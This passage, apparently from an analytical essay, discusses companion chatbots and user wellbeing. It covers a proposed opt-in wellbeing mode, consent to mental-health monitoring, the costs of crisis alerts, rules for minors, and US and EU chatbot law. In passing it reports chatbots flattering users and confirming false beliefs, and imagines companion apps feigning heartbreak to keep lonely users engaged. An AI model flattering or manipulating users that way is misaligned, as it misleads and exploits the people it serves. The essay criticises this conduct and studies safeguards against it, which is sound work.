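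Feelings are the easiest of these to ask about, but a person can feel better tonight by avoiding something that will hurt more later. Functioning is easier for other people to check, but someone has to decide what a normal life looks like, and a standard based on the average person would count a contented hermit as a failure. Reflection gives Ruth the most say, but after five months of nightly conversations, the chatbot may have shaped the view she reports, and a person with a delusion may sincerely endorse whatever strengthens it.

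One reasonable compromise is to let users set the target after careful thought, and to ask them again if their functioning declines. If Ruth stopped eating properly, the chatbot would raise it and ask whether she still wanted to spend her evenings this way. It would act against her wishes only if she were in immediate danger.

### The case for a wellbeing mode

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI companies should offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode optimized and evaluated for users' long-term wellbeing instead of their approval of the next reply. The paper defines wellbeing as how far an interaction supports a person's longer-term functioning and life outcomes. Its examples include less regret, progress towards goals, better relationships and more accurate beliefs.

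That list mixes the three targets. Aiming for less regret might mean favouring Ruth's book of stories, while aiming for better relationships might mean favouring the choir. Anderson and colleagues deliberately do not commit to one philosophical account of wellbeing, so whoever builds the mode has to decide how much each outcome counts.

The argument starts from the claim that users' approval is a poor guide in personal matters. It cites evidence that flattering replies earn good ratings, and gives the example of a user who keeps asking about somebody's mixed romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a fair answer once. After weeks of such answers, the user may still not have faced the likely truth, and no rating of a single reply would reveal the problem.

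A defender of ratings could answer that people know their own lives better than a developer does, and that a chatbot built to improve them will seem intrusive or preachy. Anderson and colleagues would keep the default, since immediate approval works well enough for tasks like coding, and add the new mode as an option. Making it optional addresses the preachiness, and some people would probably welcome it, since nearly half of participants in one experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues preferred a chatbot that didn't flatter them.

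An optional mode reaches only the people who choose it, and those whom flattery harms most may be the least likely to do so. The Claude users who thanked the chatbot for confirming a false belief, for example, had no reason to look for a mode that would contradict them.

The argument also requires that companies can measure later outcomes. Anderson and colleagues suggest asking willing users days or weeks afterwards, with established questionnaires about life satisfaction as well as questions about the particular decision. Companies would first use the answers to evaluate the mode, and train on them only once they had validated them. The paper describes three kinds of training signal, from cheapest to most expensive:

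- Score each reply for features that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as whether it helps the user tolerate uncertainty or consider another person's view.
- Train a model to predict from an unfinished conversation how things will turn out, and use its predictions as rewards along the way.
- Compare whole conversations by their later results, preferring those that left people with less regret or more clarity.

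Critics say that such answers will be sparse, noisy and biased, and that collecting them invites surveillance. Anderson and colleagues accept that measurement is difficult, but rightly argue that the present arrangement is not neutral. They point out that companies already optimize for engagement and retention, which also affect people's lives, and that nobody audits these targets for those effects.

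The new measure isn't necessarily reliable either. The easily obtained scores are also proxies, and training hard on them could produce a chatbot that asks for the other person's view in every reply without helping anyone. Comparing whole conversations has the confounding problem described earlier, since a conversation may have ended with little regret only because the user's problem was easy. A company could avoid this by assigning versions of the mode at random. It would still need to specify the long-term goal before training, as Anderson and colleagues acknowledge.

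Anderson and colleagues propose a mode that relies on users being able to consent and to override the chatbot. People could pick a role for the chatbot: a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. When the chatbot disagreed, it would briefly explain why, using the user's own goals or the evidence. The user could overrule it, change the goal or switch the chatbot's role.

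Letting users switch modes freely protects them from a bossy chatbot, but it also weakens the mode they chose when they most need it. Someone who chose a coach on Sunday because they keep texting an ex may switch to the concierge at midnight on Friday to get the text written. Refusing to switch would be paternalistic, because the chatbot would be restricting the person for their own good. Anderson and colleagues choose to let the user switch. A compromise would be to let the user decide on Sunday how hard switching should be on Friday, for example by adding a ten-minute wait.

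The more serious worry about paternalism is the power of whoever defines wellbeing. Ruth's sister may have firm ideas about healthy grief, but she advises only one widow. A company's definition could steer millions of people the same way, and a company that sells subscriptions has a reason to prefer a definition compatible with heavy use of its product.

Anderson and colleagues want companies to disclose what each mode optimizes for, publish how readily it agrees and disagrees, and repeat the tests after every major update. They concede that an opt-in does not remove all paternalism, because defaults and labels can still steer people, and want audits of those too. Disclosure would help outsiders criticize a bad definition. Users would have more control if they could also write the goal themselves, as Ruth did.

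The definition must also account for people outside the conversation. A chatbot that helps a user feel justified in a family quarrel may improve the user's mood but harm the user's brother. Anderson and colleagues would add constraints on harm to others, but they don't settle how much harm to the brother would outweigh a benefit to the user.

Some people think a company can fix these problems with features around the model, such as safety layers, without changing the model itself. Anderson and colleagues reply that a model trained for approval will keep counteracting such features. The evidence so far supports both sides. Sword Health's layer greatly improved one open model's responses in simulation, while Transluce found that most of the recent progress in consumer apps came from the models themselves.

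### Consent to monitoring

The proposed mode would look for patterns over time, such as repeated requests for reassurance, growing certainty based on weak evidence, lost sleep, or dependence on the chatbot for ordinary decisions. It would then slow the conversation, describe the pattern and ask whether the user wanted a different role, before suggesting outside help. This closed loop lets the user help choose the next step, but it requires a record of the user's life over weeks.

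Someone who agrees to talk to a chatbot has not necessarily agreed to let it estimate their mental health. Ruth has told the chatbot about her husband. A layer that combines the hour, length and wording of her messages might classify her as depressed, which she has never told anyone and may not believe. The classification might also be wrong, since even the best classifier that Sehgal and colleagues built on ChatGPT histories was little better than guessing.

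OpenAI's Trusted Contact asks for permission before it can involve a friend, which is the step many people would mind most. Users have less choice about detection. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, compared a dozen US state laws and found that all of them require companies to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Where such a law applies, consent can govern only what the company does with the information beyond the required response. One way to divide it up would be:

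| Use of the messages | What the user can see | What the user can correct | Can the user switch it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a crisis in the current chat | That it happens, and what may follow | A joke or a piece of fiction that looked like a crisis | No |
| Notes about earlier risk | The note and its expiry date | Errors, through a comment beside the note | Yes, except while there is immediate danger |
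| Estimates of mood, loneliness or dependence | The conclusion and the main reasons | Any of it | Yes |
| Alerts to another person | The recipient and the message | The facts, before the alert goes out if time allows | Yes, for adults |
| Training and experiments | Whether their chats are included | Not applicable | Yes |

Letting users comment on a risk note is safer than letting them delete it, since someone planning suicide may also say they were only joking. Users who see a live risk score could learn which words keep it low, whereas a short explanation in plain language reveals less about the detector. People who switch off the estimates will differ from those who leave them on, so the company's averages will cover only the second group.

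### When people stop confiding

Monitoring can change what people are willing to say. Sophie Rottenberg told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts that she kept from her parents and her therapist. An alert might have gotten her family involved, but she might not have told the chatbot if she had known an alert was possible.

Suppose 1,000 of a chatbot's users are suicidal. If the chatbot alerts no one, 600 of them mention it, and the chatbot's reply helps 20% of those, or 120 people. Also alerting a relative raises that share to 30%.

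| Users who still mention it | Users helped with alerts | Change from 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 180 | +60 |
| 500 | 150 | +30 |
| 400 | 120 | 0 |
| 300 | 90 | −30 |

If the alert puts off more than a third of the users who would otherwise have mentioned suicide, it does more harm than good. But a company that looked only at users who still mentioned it would see its success rate rise from 20% to 30% in every row. To detect the loss, the company could introduce alerts for randomly chosen users first, tell those users about them, and compare how many people in each group mention suicide.

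False alarms also do harm, and they usually outnumber true ones when the condition is rare. A needless helpline banner wastes a few seconds of the user's time, but a needless message to a relative can start a family row, reveal something the user wanted to keep private, and lead both of them to ignore the next one. Human review before an alert reduces these errors, but it requires a stranger to read the conversation.

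### Children

An adult usually decides about consent for a child, and that adult may be part of the problem. For example, a 15-year-old who writes about self-harm may also be writing about a violent father.

California's Adam's Law, signed on September 10, 2026, is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025. Under the statute, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, a company that determines there is a credible and imminent threat of self-harm must do at least one of two things: notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, unless that risks serious harm to the child, or let the child connect directly to the 988 crisis line or an equivalent. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects such a threat, but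 the statute lets them offer the crisis line instead.

The company must tell the child when it notifies a parent, and must warn children with linked accounts beforehand that it may do so. The warning is fair to the child, but it may deter some children from disclosing anything. A direct line to a helpline avoids that problem but depends on a child in crisis being willing to use it. The exception for serious harm is also sensible, though the company may have only the chat to help it judge what a parent will do.

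Once a company has notified a parent, it must also keep for at least three years any record of a conversation that indicates a risk of self-harm, and it may not delete the account during that time. These records could be very important to a bereaved family or a court, but a false alarm could result in a company keeping a file on a teenager for three years when there was no crisis.

New York went further in a law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on October 28, 2026 (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). From January 1, 2027, *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026) prohibits a dozen chatbot features for users under 18, including two that a closed-loop safety layer would need. A chatbot may not ask a minor unprompted questions about their emotions that go beyond a direct response. It also may not use information about a minor's health or wellbeing that it acquired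 more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session.

Both rules have good reasons behind them, since companion apps can use memory and emotional questions to deepen attachment, but neither contains an exception for safety. If a 16-year-old mentions suicide, an older New York law still requires the chatbot to refer them to a crisis service, but the new law seems to prevent it from asking the next day whether they feel any better. OpenAI's safety summaries, which carry a note about earlier risk into later chats, would also seem to be illegal for these users.

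Under Adam's Law, by contrast, companies must turn off a child's persistent memory by default from July 2027, but information needed for the child's safety does not count as persistent memory. The same note would therefore probably be legal in California. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the nonprofit Future of Privacy Forum, said the New York law raises questions about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins", according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

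Both states have also partly chosen the target. California requires reasonable measures to stop chatbots from encouraging children to rely on them for emotional support, and by default it limits children's use to an hour per session and two hours a day. If Ruth were 15, her nightly hour would be just within the default limit, but the law would still require reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging her to rely on it for emotional support.

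### Detection, response and proof in current law

State legislators introduced about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states in 2026 (Future of Privacy Forum, *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, 2026). New York's companion-chatbot law, the first of its kind, took effect on November 5, 2025, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day (Mitrani, *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*). Its main section is *Prohibitions and requirements* (New York State Senate, 2025). California followed with *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), and Oregon with *Senate Bill 1546* (2026). The table compares what these laws require with the newer rules for minors and with European law.

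| Law | In force | Detection | Response | Evidence that the response works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, companion law | Since November 2025 | Reasonable efforts | Referral to a crisis service | Not required |
| California, SB 243 | Yes; annual reports from July 2027 | Evidence-based measurement of suicidal thoughts | Referral to a crisis service | Not required |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | January 2027 | Evidence-based | Referral, then a further step if the user continues to express suicidal thoughts | Not required |
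| California, Adam's Law (minors) | Main duties from July 2027 | Credible and imminent threats | Referral, plus a parental alert or direct access to a helpline | Partly, through audits |
| New York, S. 9051-B (minors) | January 2027 | Not required | Bans certain features | Not required |
| EU AI Act, prohibited practices | Since February 2025 | Not required | Bans harmful manipulation | Not required |
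| EU data protection law | Since 2018 | Restricted, not required | Not required | Not required |

Oregon's law comes closest to requiring a fast closed loop because the user's response to a referral determines the next step. If the user continues to express suicidal thoughts, the chatbot must provide "additional intervention", and the company must use clinical best practices and expertise to decide how. Tobey and colleagues note that Colorado and Georgia also require escalation for repeated or severe signs of crisis. None of these laws requires a company to check whether the second step worked better than the first.

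Oregon's law also covers fewer products than California's, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart Chatbot Laws* (2026) explains. It applies to systems designed to simulate a relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics and keeping up a personal dialogue. A good safety layer might do all three, but doing so for safety would not by itself make a chatbot a simulated companion.

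California and Oregon will require companies to report how many crisis referrals they make each year. This number is easy to audit, but like a count of distress messages, it can fall because users have learned to avoid the subject. A company could get very different results by following up a random sample of referrals and counting how many people reached help. It could not include those results in California's official report, which the law limits to the referral count and descriptions of the company's protocols.

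Under both laws, people injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Because a missed referral could be a violation and a needless one generally isn't, a cautious company has a reason to set its detection threshold low and accept many false alarms. A needless banner is a small burden, but many of them may make users less willing to talk.

Adam's Law is the only one of these laws that requires evidence about whether protections work. Companies that allow children to use their companion chatbots must pay for an independent audit. For existing products, the first is due by January 1, 2029, with another every two years. The auditor must document the testing "performed to evaluate the efficacy of the mitigations" (bill text published by CalMatters, 2026). The law does not define efficacy, so a company might be able to rely on tests of its chatbot's replies to simulated teenagers.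 The law also requires one test with real children and parents, which measures whether they can find and use the safety features.

European law mainly limits what a safety layer may do. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and lead them into decisions likely to cause significant harm. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. A companion app that pretended to be heartbroken whenever a lonely user tried to leave might break these rules, but only if the harm was serious enough.

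The Act also bans AI that infers emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. It defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. A layer that infers distress from Ruth's typed words falls outside this definition, but one that infers it from her voice could fall within it.

Data protection law covers both cases. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, information that reveals someone's mental health is health data, and a company needs a special justification to process it, such as explicit consent. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that information from which someone could deduce a sensitive fact may have the same protection. An estimate that Ruth is depressed would probably count as health data, even if she had never mentioned depression. The regulation's exception for protecting someone's life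 applies only when the person is unable to consent, so it is a poor basis for scanning everyone's chats. Europeans can also ask to see such data, have errors corrected, and withdraw their consent as easily as they gave it.

Protection in the US depends much more on the state. Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023 covers health facts that a company infers from other information. Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs a Wave of Tech Legislation in NY* (2025) reports that Governor Hochul rejected a health-data privacy measure for New York in December 2025. A company that runs the same safety layer everywhere may therefore have to check users in New York for signs of suicidal thoughts and be able to justify the same checks in France.
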